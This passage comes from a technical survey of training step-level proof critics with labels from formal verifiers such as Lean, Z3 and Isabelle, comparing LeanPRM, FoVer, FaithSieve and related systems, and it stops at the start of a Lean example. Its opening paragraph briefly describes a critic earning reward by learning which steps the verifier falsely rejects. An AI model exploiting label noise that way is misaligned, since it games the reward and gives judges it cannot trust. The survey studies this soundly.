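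A bigger concern for users of LeanPRM is that Lean's false rejections are systematic. Lean is presumably more likely to fail on steps that are awkward to formalize, such as a whole induction in one sentence, and a critic can earn reward by learning which sentences those are. Gupta and Joshi found the worst outcomes, including complete collapse, when the model being trained could itself produce the trigger for a false reward. A LeanPRM critic can't do that because it doesn't write the proofs it judges. They found that systematic errors of the kind it does face tended to gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. The gains on human-graded benchmarks suggest that the damage so far is tolerable, but nobody has measured how much better the critic would be with clean labels.

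### The missing control

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list several limitations of their work. A model separated mathematical errors from errors in formalization, and a single judge checked a sample of its classifications. The same pipeline and Claude models produced both LeanPRM-Bench and the training data, so the evidence that the critics generalize comes mostly from the other four benchmarks. The negative examples are all Claude's mistakes, which may be less varied than those a critic will meet elsewhere.

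The most important limitation is that the comparison with PRM800K doesn't isolate the effect of where the step labels came from. The two training sets also differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions, the length of the arguments and the rule for what counts as an error. PRM800K consists of solutions that a GPT-4-based model wrote for problems with final answers, while LeanPRM consists of proofs by much stronger models. A critic trained on LeanPRM might do better on Olympiad proofs because its training data were proofs, regardless of where the labels came from.

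To separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of practicing on proofs, the team could have a language model label the same LeanPRM proofs, train a critic on those labels with the same recipe, and compare it with the critic trained on Lean's labels. They did not run this experiment and acknowledge that they cannot yet tell the two effects apart. Their audit makes the omission more serious, because if Claude Opus 5 is right about the steps it disputed, its labels for the incorrect proofs would be more accurate than the ones Lean helped to produce.

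## Do labels from purely formal reasoning carry over to prose?

Each LeanPRM label depends on a sentence and a line of Lean meaning the same thing. FoVer avoids this by using training data that is formal throughout. In *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues trained critics on this data and tested them on ordinary prose. The labels are easy to produce, and there is no formalization gap in the training data because the critic reads exactly the text that the program checked. This leaves open whether a critic that learned to find errors in symbols can find them in English.

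### How FoVer labels a step

Half of the training data comes from logic puzzles. A model receives a list of facts written in symbols and tries to prove or disprove a hypothesis. Each step cites some facts and draws a conclusion, and Z3 checks each step separately. A step is valid exactly when the cited facts and the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable, meaning they cannot all be true together.

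In a problem with premises A → B, B → C and A, and goal C, a sound solution first derives B from A and A → B. Z3 checks this step by testing whether A, A → B and ¬B can all be true. The first two force B to be true, so the set is unsatisfiable and the step is valid. The next step, which derives C from B and B → C, passes the same check. If a model instead derived C by citing only A → B and B → C, Z3 would find that both premises and ¬C hold when A, B and C are all false. That step is invalid, even though C follows from the full list of premises.

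This also happens in the real data. In one training example, a Llama model concludes ¬B from a fact about BA, an unrelated proposition. Z3 rejects the step, even though another listed fact states ¬B. The label therefore reflects whether the inference is valid, which is what a critic of proofs needs to learn, rather than whether the conclusion is true.

The other half comes from school word problems written as Isabelle theorems. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues run it once for each step, replacing the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`. Each run takes about three seconds. Because each step is checked separately, it can count as correct even if it builds on an earlier mistake, whereas LeanPRM marks everything after the first failure as incorrect. As with Lean, a rejection may mean only that a tactic failed, and most steps in the published examples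 rely on one automatic simplification command. The arithmetic is easy, so false rejections are probably rarer than in LeanPRM.

Bad translation of a word problem into a formal theorem does little harm here. One theorem about ages assumes that Simon's age in 2010 is the current age plus 2010 − 2022 + 2005, which would make Simon over 2,000 years old. The model then replaces that sum with 83, and Isabelle rejects the step. The label is right, because the critic is given the same absurd assumption as Isabelle and never the original word problem.

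Small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, made the errors themselves. In the first version, the larger Llama 3.3 70B rewrote their word-problem solutions in Isabelle, so it may have introduced some of the errors. The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Reaching that balance took some selection, because only about 14% of the steps in the first version's Isabelle proofs were wrong.

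Training is ordinary supervised learning. The critic reads a problem x and the steps s₁, …, sₜ, and answers with one word about the last step, "correct" or "incorrect". Training minimizes

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x, s₁, …, sₜ),

where the sum runs over the N labeled steps and y is the word that Z3 or Isabelle supplied. A step costs 0.11 if the critic gave the right word a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. At test time, a step's score is the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect", and a solution's score is that of its weakest step.

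### Results on mathematical prose

On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, expressed here as a percentage. Guessing gives 50. In the revised version of their paper, training raised the Qwen critic from 75.9 to 85.8 and the Llama critic from 67.4 to 77.3. These gains are large, given that the training used only symbols and the test consists of prose solutions, many of them to much harder problems.

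Qwen critics trained on labeled prose still score higher. In the first version of FoVer, which used a slightly different training set, the Qwen critic scored 87.6. A critic trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 92.0, and one trained on Monte Carlo estimates combined with a stronger model's judgments scored 95.3. Those two had an advantage because they were built on a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics and trained on mathematical prose. Among the Llama critics, FoVer's scored 75.9, about the same as two trained on Monte Carlo labels, which scored 73.8 and 75.6.

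### Results on dissimilar tasks

To test transfer more broadly, the team had each critic choose the best of several answers to the same question. The twelve benchmarks included natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. In the revised version, which used seven answers per question, the gains were smaller than on ProcessBench. On types of task absent from the training data, the gains were statistically significant for Llama but not for Qwen.

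The first version's results, with five answers to choose from, show how uneven the gains were. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Task | Llama, random pick | Llama, untrained critic | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, random pick | Qwen, untrained critic | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (inference) | 30.4 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| HANS (inference) | 74.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
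| Temporal sequences | 87.2 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Tracking objects | 85.6 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Word sorting | 36.4 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

The Llama critic improved clearly on HANS, which tests whether models judge inferences by superficial cues, and on two of the three BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The Qwen critic gained one question out of 250 on each of ANLI, HANS and object tracking. Both trained critics did worse than a random pick on ANLI, so neither showed useful transfer to that task.

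FoVer's averages were slightly higher than those of every rival critic tested. The best rivals reached 58.5 with Llama and 62.8 with Qwen, and tended to be better at mathematics and worse elsewhere. However, taking the most common of the five answers, which needs no critic, scored 59.2 with Llama, beating FoVer, and 62.7 with Qwen, nearly matching it.

Picking answers is a rough test of a critic, because a critic loses credit for correctly rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through a bad step. Kamoi and colleagues read the step scores in a sample of cases where the trained and untrained critics chose differently. They found many cases where a critic lost credit this way, and few where training had made the step scores worse.

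Another way to apply proof assistants to non-mathematical prose is to train the model that does the reasoning. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates logic problems from English into Lean and rewards a model partly for proofs that Lean accepts. The model improved on six logic benchmarks, but it did not learn to judge arguments written by others.

### Planting errors and rendering them in prose

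With FoVer, the critic has to get from symbols to English entirely on its own. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build part of that step into the training data. They take a chain of symbolic deductions that a prover has verified and change one step into an error of a known type. The prover then recomputes everything after that step as if the error were true. For most error types, it also checks that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. Finally, a language model turns the correct and corrupted chains into prose, using the same names and background story for both.

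One example is about a baker called Monkey Buns. The rules and known facts imply that baking brings him joy if and only if he makes pastries shaped like animals. The correct chain first establishes that he makes these pastries, then concludes that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain concludes that baking brings him joy without establishing that he makes the pastries. Both chains end with the same true conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery, so a critic can't catch the error by checking the ending and has to notice the missing premise.

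The labels mark exactly where the planted error is, which is an advantage over LeanPRM, but their variety is limited. Chi and Wang use eleven error types, and three kinds of confusion among "and", "or", "exactly one of" and "equivalent to" make up 54% of the 20,000 training examples. Another 6% are "redundant steps", which repeat a valid inference. Repetition is poor style, but most readers of a proof would not call it an error, so a critic trained to flag it will raise some incorrect objections.

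#### What the trained critic could do

When the critic chose among eight answers, training raised its average score on seven reasoning tasks from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best rival critics scored 57.5% and 61.0%, respectively. The comparison with majority voting is unreliable for Llama. The published table gives voting a score of 72.0% on a task where at least one of the eight answers was correct only 60.4% of the time, which is impossible. The table also gives voting's average over the seven tasks as 57.4%, but the listed scores average 60.9%, which is higher than the trained critic's average.

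On ProcessBench, the Llama critic's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Chi and Wang call this preliminary, and it is weak evidence of transfer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a score of 19.2 means that at least one of them is below about 20%. A critic that accepts every solution scores 0. The Llama critic may have started out giving the same verdict almost every time, and varying it a little could account for much of the rise.

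#### Planted errors and models' own errors

Training on planted errors may also be poor preparation for handling natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They inserted mistakes into correct worked solutions and trained each model to announce the mistake and fix it. Then they gave it solutions containing either more planted mistakes or mistakes that a model of the same kind had made naturally.

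On multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model fell from 94% to 8%. The best case was the same Qwen model on multiplication, which fell from 100% to 78%. The planted errors were fairly realistic, at least for multiplication. When the team sampled 10,000 planted versions of each step that Gemma had got wrong, the samples included Gemma's exact mistake 99% of the time.

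These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were checking their work as they wrote it, so the drop might be smaller for a separate critic. The drop is still a reason to prefer FoVer's errors, which models made while trying to solve the problem. Asking a language model to plant more natural errors does not easily solve this. When Wu and colleagues tried, the model often flagged the mistake in the text, as happened with LeanPRM's "joint" procedure.

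No study directly compares FoVer with Chi and Wang's method. Their evaluations share two base models and several benchmarks, but untrained Llama scores 27.2% on ANLI in one and 72.9% in the other, so the tests must differ too much for the results to be compared.

### Does VeriBound explain the transfer?

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's results with a theorem. It gives an upper limit on a critic's error on new tasks, using PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average error of a distribution of models rather than of one model. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

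R_test ≤ R_train + Δ + D + 2D·Lip + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ)) / 2m] + 2ℜ.

The left side is the expected error on the test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms on the right are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_train | The critic's average error on the training labels |
| Δ | The share of training labels that the formal tool gets wrong |
| D | The total variation distance between training steps and test steps: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap |
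| 2D·Lip | An extra penalty if small changes in a step can change the critic's score sharply |
| The square root | The uncertainty from having only m training steps. It grows with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far training moved the critics (Q) from a starting distribution (P) chosen before seeing the data |
| 2ℜ | The Rademacher complexity, doubled: how well this family of critics could fit random labels |

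The theorem gives no useful guarantee here because D is close to 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of steps. Nearly every training step belongs to the set of steps written in Isabelle or in FoVer's logical notation, and almost no step of an English solution does. More training data wouldn't reduce D. It would only shrink the square root, which with 40,000 steps and δ = 0.05 is already about 0.01 plus whatever the KL term adds.

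The complexity term alone would probably also make the bound useless. A model with billions of parameters can presumably memorize 40,000 random labels, and 2ℜ is about 1 for a family of critics that flexible.

The theorem also makes some doubtful assumptions. It treats training steps as independent draws, although steps from one solution share a problem and often a mistake. More seriously, D compares only the steps, not the rules for labeling them. Isabelle rejects an equation that rounds a number, while a human grader may accept the same rounding in prose. The bound has no term for that difference, so it could fail even if D were 0. This matters in practice, since one of the FoVer critic's published errors is being too strict about rounding.

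Rahman and Alsharari nevertheless report that the bound is within a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 of the measured error. Their tables do not support this. In one table, D is 0.30 but the whole bound is 0.252, even though the formula adds D to other terms that cannot be negative. In another, the bound moves further above the measured error when terms are removed, even though removing a non-negative term cannot raise it. The measured error also differs between tables, from about 21% in one to 8% in another.

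So the bound in VeriBound doesn't help decide how much formal data to collect or predict which tasks a critic will handle. Its one sensible lesson is that transfer depends on how similar the training and test steps are, but VeriBound lacks what a useful theory would need, a measure of similarity that ignores notation and compares the reasoning.

### Valid inference, format or caution?

Without a theory to rely on, it is unclear what FoVer's critics learned. They might have learned to check whether a conclusion follows, or only to express a judgment in the required format or to judge everything more harshly.

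General suspicion cannot explain the main result. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering them all by the same amount would leave it unchanged. Choosing the best of several answers also depends only on order. A critic could still improve by giving lower scores to certain kinds of steps, such as long ones, if those contain more errors.

In some cases, the trained critic seems to be really checking the reasoning. In one ANLI question, Cooper Manning is described as the "older bro" of Peyton and Eli, but a Qwen solution contains the false conclusion that Peyton and Eli are older than Cooper. The untrained critic gave that step a score of 1.00 and the trained one 0.56. Another solution contains the correct step that the text contradicts the claim that Peyton and Eli are older. The untrained critic gave that step 0.00 and the trained one 0.98. Kamoi and colleagues chose this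 example to illustrate an improvement, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Format is harder to rule out as an explanation. The baseline critics were the original models, given instructions but no training, and they had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning first. A model may be able to tell good steps from bad ones but express this poorly through the probabilities of two words. A comparison between model sizes hints that this happened. In the first version, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic scored 87.6 on ProcessBench, while an untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 83.4. Training took about an hour on four GPUs and used grade-school problems and logic puzzles. This seems unlikely to have taught the small model more about Olympiad solutions than the large one knew. The small model more likely learned to report what it could already detect.

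Results from training on only one kind of formal data also suggest that something general carries over. Trained only on logic puzzles, which contain no arithmetic, the Qwen critic rose from 75.6 to 83.5, about two-thirds of the full gain. It may have learned a general sense of valid inference, but practice with the answer format could also explain the gain. For the Llama critic, logic puzzles alone gave 79.2 and Isabelle proofs alone 83.5, but the two together gave only 75.9. If the critic were steadily learning what makes a step valid, adding more examples should not have lowered the score so much. Kamoi and colleagues found this counterintuitive and called for a more stable training method.

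They also chose the learning rate by testing critics on three prose tasks, so the method used some prose. The untrained baselines got no comparable tuning.

I think formal labels improve critics of mathematical prose, though a good part of the improvement probably comes from learning the format. The evidence that they help with non-mathematical prose comes largely from one Llama model. Researchers could separate the effects of format and inference fairly cheaply by training the same models in the same one-word format on a few hundred labeled prose steps, then comparing the AUROC gain with the gain from the 40,000 formal steps.

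## Can an existing prose proof be translated and checked piece by piece?

LeanPRM and FoVer both avoid translation, so neither can label an existing prose proof, and nearly all proofs exist only in prose. Several groups have built systems that translate such proofs into Lean one step at a time and use the outcome for each step as evidence about the prose.

The prose has to be translated step by step because a prover given the whole theorem can prove it without checking a false step in the prose, such as x = y in the flawed proof about squares. This locality problem gets worse as provers improve, because a better prover needs less help from the intermediate steps to get from the assumptions to the conclusion.

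### How FaithSieve checks a step

FaithSieve, a system that Wang and colleagues released in August 2026, first splits each written step into pieces that contain one inference each, because a single sentence may substitute a value, introduce a fact and change the goal. The language model that does the splitting is prompted to leave mathematical errors uncorrected and to keep every constant, assumption and decisive word, such as "only" or "unique".

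The model then arranges the pieces into a tree of proof states, which resemble Lean's but are written in prose. Each state is a pair (Γ, G), where Γ is the list of facts available so far and G is the current goal. For the flawed proof, the first state has Γ = {x² = y²} and G = "|x| = |y|". Step 1 adds x = y to Γ and leaves G unchanged. A proof by cases would split the tree into branches, each with its own extra assumption.

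An olympiad proof has about 16 inferences on average, too many to check all of them in Lean. FaithSieve therefore has a model give each one a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then concentrates on the earliest inference that scores above 0.6 and up to six inferences before it.

Each selected inference becomes one or more obligations, which are explicit statements that must be true for the inference to be valid. A new fact must follow from Γ, a set of cases must cover every possibility, and a new goal must be enough to prove the old one. When an inference both adds a fact and changes the goal, FaithSieve checks the fact first, so that the proof cannot use it as a premise before establishing it. Step 1 of the flawed proof gives the obligation "for all real x and y, if x² = y² then x = y".

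A model translates the obligation into Lean, and another model call, the faithfulness gate, judges whether the translation makes the same claim. The gate computes

S_faith = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol.

S_prem measures how well the Lean statement preserves the assumptions in the prose, and S_conc does the same for the conclusion. S_hol is the average of five broader scores, including ones for the direction of an implication and whether the objects are the same. If the score is too low, the translator gets a report of the differences and tries again.

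The formula can give a high score to a translation that adds an assumption in the Lean, because S_prem averages over the assumptions in the prose. Suppose the translator adds that x and y are not negative, which makes the false step provable. The original assumptions are all still there, so S_prem and S_conc can both be 1. If the gate lowers one of the five broader scores to 0.5, the total is still 0.9.

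Once a statement passes the gate, FaithSieve tries to prove it in Lean if the inference looked sound. If the inference looked wrong, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample, such as the numbers 1 and −1 for step 1. Purely numerical claims go to SymPy, a computer algebra library. The result is "inconclusive" if ten minutes of proof search produce nothing or if the statement never passes the gate.

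FaithSieve requires an accepted proof to label a step "refuted", just as it does to label one "passed". A failed proof attempt therefore does not count against a step, whereas in LeanPRM it can.

FaithSieve judges the whole proof less strictly. It returns the earliest step with reliable evidence against it, and that evidence can include agreement between Lean's diagnostics and a model's own review. If there is no such step, a language model reads all the evidence and answers "correct" or names a risky step.

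A refutation also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one published example, a proof concludes that a = 4/3 from 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. Lean proves that a cannot be 4/3, but it doesn't check the accompanying explanation, which incorrectly gives the value as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5.

### How much does the Lean evidence help?

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o had written and mathematics PhD students had marked. The proofs covered 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 problems from university textbooks. Running on GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave the right answer, either "correct" or the first bad step, for 81.43% of the olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 72.29% when it judged the proofs directly. On the university proofs, FaithSieve scored 84.5% and GPT-5.4 alone scored 75.0%.

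They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on the olympiad proofs:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithSieve | 81.43 | 74.00 |
| Direct judging | 72.29 | 53.71 |
| Proof-state tree only | 75.71 | 65.71 |
| Small inferences reviewed in prose, no Lean | 73.43 | 71.14 |
| Lean without the faithfulness gate | 70.86 | 70.86 |
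| Lean on whole written steps | 60.86 | 62.29 |

The last row shows the locality problem. With GPT-5.4, the system scored 11 points below direct judging when it used Lean evidence about whole written steps. When it used Lean evidence without the gate, it also scored below both direct judging and the version without Lean. With both safeguards, Lean added 8 points to the prose-only version for GPT-5.4 but only about 3 for Qwen, a much smaller model. Most of Qwen's improvement came from breaking the proof into small inferences.

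Nearly all of FaithSieve's improvement over direct judging is in recognizing correct proofs and locating errors more precisely. On the olympiad set, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs when judging directly, while FaithSieve rejected 14. Both accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. FaithSieve also correctly located the first error in 13 more proofs. On the university set, it reduced false alarms from 22 to 9, but missed errors rose from 4 to 6.

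Human audits found weaknesses in the individual parts. Splitting up the steps preserved the first error in 43 of 50 proofs, but in the other 7, the later stages checked an altered argument. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful. The gate had accepted 13 of those 20, including five with added or strengthened assumptions. It is surprising that a gate that misses so many unfaithful statements adds more than 10 points. However, the experiment without it also relaxed a second threshold, for translation confidence, so the gate may not account for the whole gain.

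#### Is it worth 137 times the tokens?

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, while direct judging used 911. Direct judging is also a weak baseline because its prompt allowed only the answer "correct" or a step number, with no written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone explained the gain by giving Qwen3.5-9B similar amounts of computation without Lean. They used 200 examples from BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of model-written reasoning with marked errors. FaithSieve scored 61.0%, while a majority vote over 241 direct judgments, which used about as much computation, scored 51.0%. The votes mostly repeated the same mistakes, and all 241 were identical on 90 of the 200 examples. The best prose-only system, in which models challenged and defended possible errors, scored 55.5% using 83% as many tokens as FaithSieve.

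These results make it unlikely that repeated sampling would be enough. But the 200 examples involve arithmetic, tracking objects and matching brackets, not mathematical proofs, and Qwen's thinking mode was off. A fairer test would give a strong reasoning model 125,000 tokens to think about each olympiad proof.

### What does a failed step tell us?

Other systems use Lean's failures more freely. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each step of a solution, whose proof would justify that step. A prover then tried up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

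The prover proved 81.2% of 30,809 such theorems, but whether a step was proved was only weakly related to whether its solution was right. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps and 51% of all steps, including those never sent to the prover. The relationship is weak partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps, and probably also because some steps were translated badly. Even an example that the team wrote into the translator's prompt is mistranslated. The prose sets x = 2, but the Lean theorem assumes x = 3, which makes its conclusion false.

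Liu and colleagues dealt with the noise by looking at the whole sequence of states. They trained a very small neural network to predict from this sequence alone whether the final answer was right. They then combined its score with that of an ordinary process reward model:

score = (score from states)^α · (score from PRM)^(1−α),

where α sets the weight of each. When these scores chose among five Llama 3.1 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the states alone picked a right answer 55.1% of the time, the best PRM 58.1% and the combination 60.0%. Majority voting got 50.5%. It is impressive that a network that never reads the solution comes so close to a PRM, although the sequence also reveals how many steps the solution has, which may be a useful clue in itself.

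*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype tutor for proofs about the natural numbers. GPT-4o-mini translates each sentence of a student's proof into one Lean tactic. The system treats any compiler error, except a message that goals remain unsolved, as the student's mistake rather than a translation error. The test proofs were unusually tidy because the team wrote them so that each sentence matched exactly one tactic. Even with these proofs and an instructor's solution in the prompt, the model faithfully translated only 18.0% of the correct proofs.

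The rate for incorrect proofs was 30.1%, but the standard was lower. The translation had to match only up to the first error, and the faulty step only had to produce a compiler error, so a garbled translation of that step would count as a success. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate a student's error from a translation error, and they tested the full tutor only on proofs it had translated successfully.

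Giving the model the instructor's solution improved its translations, but in 51% of the wrong translations, the model had copied a tactic from that solution instead of using the one that matched the student's sentence. If the student's sentence is wrong, copying the instructor's tactic removes the error from the translation.

### Proof faithfulness and silent repair

A translation is useful to a critic only if it keeps any errors in the prose proof. The formal proof must therefore reach its conclusion by the same steps as the prose, a property called proof faithfulness. Lean does not enforce this. It treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal (a rule called proof irrelevance), so it accepts a proof that ignores the original argument as readily as one that follows it.

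*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a formal proof can differ from a prose proof of the same theorem, using Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Let the angles at B and C be equal, and suppose that AB is longer than AC. Mark D on AB so that DB equals AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are equal, although one is only part of the other. This is impossible, so AB equals AC. A much shorter Lean proof flips the triangle over and lays it on itself. This proof is valid, but it contains no point D and no contradiction, so checking it could not expose a mistake in Euclid's argument.

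Their system, Pistis, requires five things of a faithful translation:

- The pieces of prose, put together in order, make up the whole proof.
- Each piece makes one assertion.
- The formal versions of that assertion and its assumptions mean the same as the prose.
- The formal assertions come in the same order as in the prose.
- Any proposition that a piece cites appears in the formal proof before that piece's assertion.

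A script can check the first condition and the last two. Human experts checked the other two, though a language model could take their place. Mao and colleagues say that even these conditions do not guarantee faithfulness, and that complete faithfulness is impossible. Prose proofs leave out details that Lean requires in a formal proof. Euclid, for example, considers only the case where AB is the longer side, and the Lean version has to prove that the other case works the same way.

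When Pistis can't prove a step, it can try to refute it, either by showing that the step is false whenever the theorem's assumptions hold or by finding one case where the assumptions hold and the step fails. Refuting x = y in the flawed proof requires the second method, because numbers with equal squares are sometimes equal.

Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and marked 52 gaps. Two were wrong citations in the English edition, one of which uses a proposition about bisecting an angle to justify bisecting a line. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof that wrongly claimed an angle was a right angle. These cases show that the method can find real errors, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how many it would catch in a collection of flawed proofs.

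#### How often do translators repair errors?

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested translation by making small changes to existing proofs. They changed a number, reversed a symbol, or deleted the justification for a step while keeping its conclusion. Seven models translated the edited proofs, and another model judged whether each translation kept the change or restored the original.

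Most translations restored the original content of the proof instead of keeping the edits made to it. The five models not designed for translating proofs (four theorem provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro) kept changed numbers and symbols in an average of 6.3% of the cases where the result was clear. Two specialized systems, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept them in 41.8% and 26.1% of such cases. In one proof, 4 = 2² was changed to 4 = 5², but ProofBridge produced Lean code stating that 4 = 2². When a justification was missing, the models restored it in 57% to 86% of the clear cases on miniF2F.

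The models were much more likely to preserve a change to the theorem than a change to its proof. ProofBridge preserved about 80% of the changes to miniF2F theorems. This suggests that the models were mostly searching for any proof of the given theorem. Gui and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot expose errors in a prose proof.

The instructions probably made the repairs more common, because the models were told to write Lean that compiles, and a false step cannot compile unless the model leaves a `sorry`. Gui and colleagues suggest that prompts or training that reward models for keeping errors and gaps might help.

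#### Translating without proving

LeanSide, the classroom system that Guo and colleagues tested with linear algebra students, reduces this pressure by separating translation from proof. One module translates each of the student's assertions into a Lean statement followed by `sorry`, and another module then tries to prove it. The first module can therefore translate a false claim without having to make it provable. It changed the meaning of about a fifth of the wrong steps, a far lower share than in Gui and colleagues' tests, although students' mistakes and deliberate edits may not be equally easy to preserve.

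Wrong steps were still about ten times as likely as correct ones to lose their meaning in translation, with only 18 of 1,038 correct steps affected. In 12 cases, this happened because Lean checks types even in a statement without a proof. If a student forgets to transpose a matrix, the dimensions may no longer match, and Lean rejects the statement with a type error. The translator then revises the statement until it compiles, adding the missing transpose even though it was told to preserve mistakes. FaithSieve also repairs type errors before its gate compares the statement with the prose, so it has the same risk.

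LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into English so the student can compare it with what they wrote. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it. Similarly, a labeling system could perhaps treat any change needed to make a statement compile as a sign of a possible error.

LeanSide's rejections are less helpful. It reported errors in some fully correct proofs and marked 4 others as incomplete. Of its 97 error messages for rejected steps, 61 described the mistake as a human collaborator would. The module that wrote the messages was given only the Lean code and the compiler's output, which often concerned much finer details than anything the student had written.

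#### Large jumps within one step

The locality problem can return inside a single step. If a student jumps from the assumptions straight to the conclusion, a prover may fill in the whole argument and accept the jump. To address this, Mehta, Lu and colleagues, in *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, had a related version of the tutor compare each Lean proof with the instructor's grading rubric. If the proof of one claim covers two or more rubric items, the system treats the claim as a jump and withholds credit. On 50 student answers to one problem, this raised agreement with human graders from 57.1% to 62.1%. The method needs a rubric for every problem, which new research doesn't have.

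### Which results could serve as training labels?

None of these projects has trained a critic of prose on its results. So far, the teams have used them to judge finished proofs, choose among answers or give feedback to students:

| System | Results that could become labels | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | Passed and refuted inferences | Finding the first error in a finished proof |
| Safe | Proved steps, after a faithfulness check | Choosing among answers; training a small network that reads only the states |
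| LeanTutor | Steps that compile, after a faithfulness check | Feedback in a prototype tutor |
| LeanSide | Verified steps that kept their meaning | Live feedback to students |
| Pistis | Proved steps, refutations and marked gaps | Formalizing and checking Euclid |

FaithSieve's refutations are the most promising source of negative labels at scale. They mark a precise location, and some come with a counterexample that a critic could learn to give as its reason. Leaving out the inconclusive results would remove most failures caused by the formalization, but some labels would still be wrong because of unfaithful translation. In the audit, 13 of the 118 statements that the gate accepted did not match the prose.

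The labels would also depend on which inferences the underlying model flags as suspicious, because only those are checked in Lean. In an audit of 25 flawed proofs, the search included the first error in 23, so it misses few errors of the kind GPT-4o makes in these problems. It might miss subtler errors more often, which are the errors a critic most needs to learn to catch.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Running FaithSieve on as many proofs as LeanPRM kept would take about 1.3 billion tokens at the rate measured with GPT-5.4. That is expensive for a university group but affordable for a large lab.

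Safe's "not proved" is a poor negative label because it doesn't separate false steps from bad translations and failed searches. Liu and colleagues say that this noise prevents them from giving each step a precise reward, and they leave reinforcement learning for future work. LeanTutor's compiler errors have the same problem. Pistis's labels are more carefully checked, but they cover only 92 propositions in elementary geometry, and human experts had to approve the translation of each sentence.

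## What can go wrong between a sentence and an accepted formal proof?

Lean's kernel vouches for formal statements, but a critic needs labels for prose. Several steps lie in between, and an error at any of them can put a wrong label into the training data. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow such errors through the benchmarks that researchers use to score theorem provers. A pipeline that labels prose for critics has nearly the same links:

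| Link | What can go wrong | Result for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | The source is false, ambiguous or missing context | Lean may reject a faithful translation |
| Formal statement | It makes a different claim from the prose | Lean's verdict concerns the wrong claim |
| Formal proof | It takes a different route from the prose proof | Errors in the prose go unnoticed |
| Checker's verdict | The software accepts something nobody proved, or a tactic fails on a true step | The label can be wrong in either direction |
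| Recorded label | The pipeline records "not proved" as "false", or puts an error at the wrong sentence | The critic learns to object to sound steps |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that most defects arise in translating the problem into a formal statement. But the source itself can also be wrong. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula swaps x and u, so even a faithful translation of the problem would be wrong.

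### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use it to show how easily a translation can go wrong. A faithful Lean version is:

```lean
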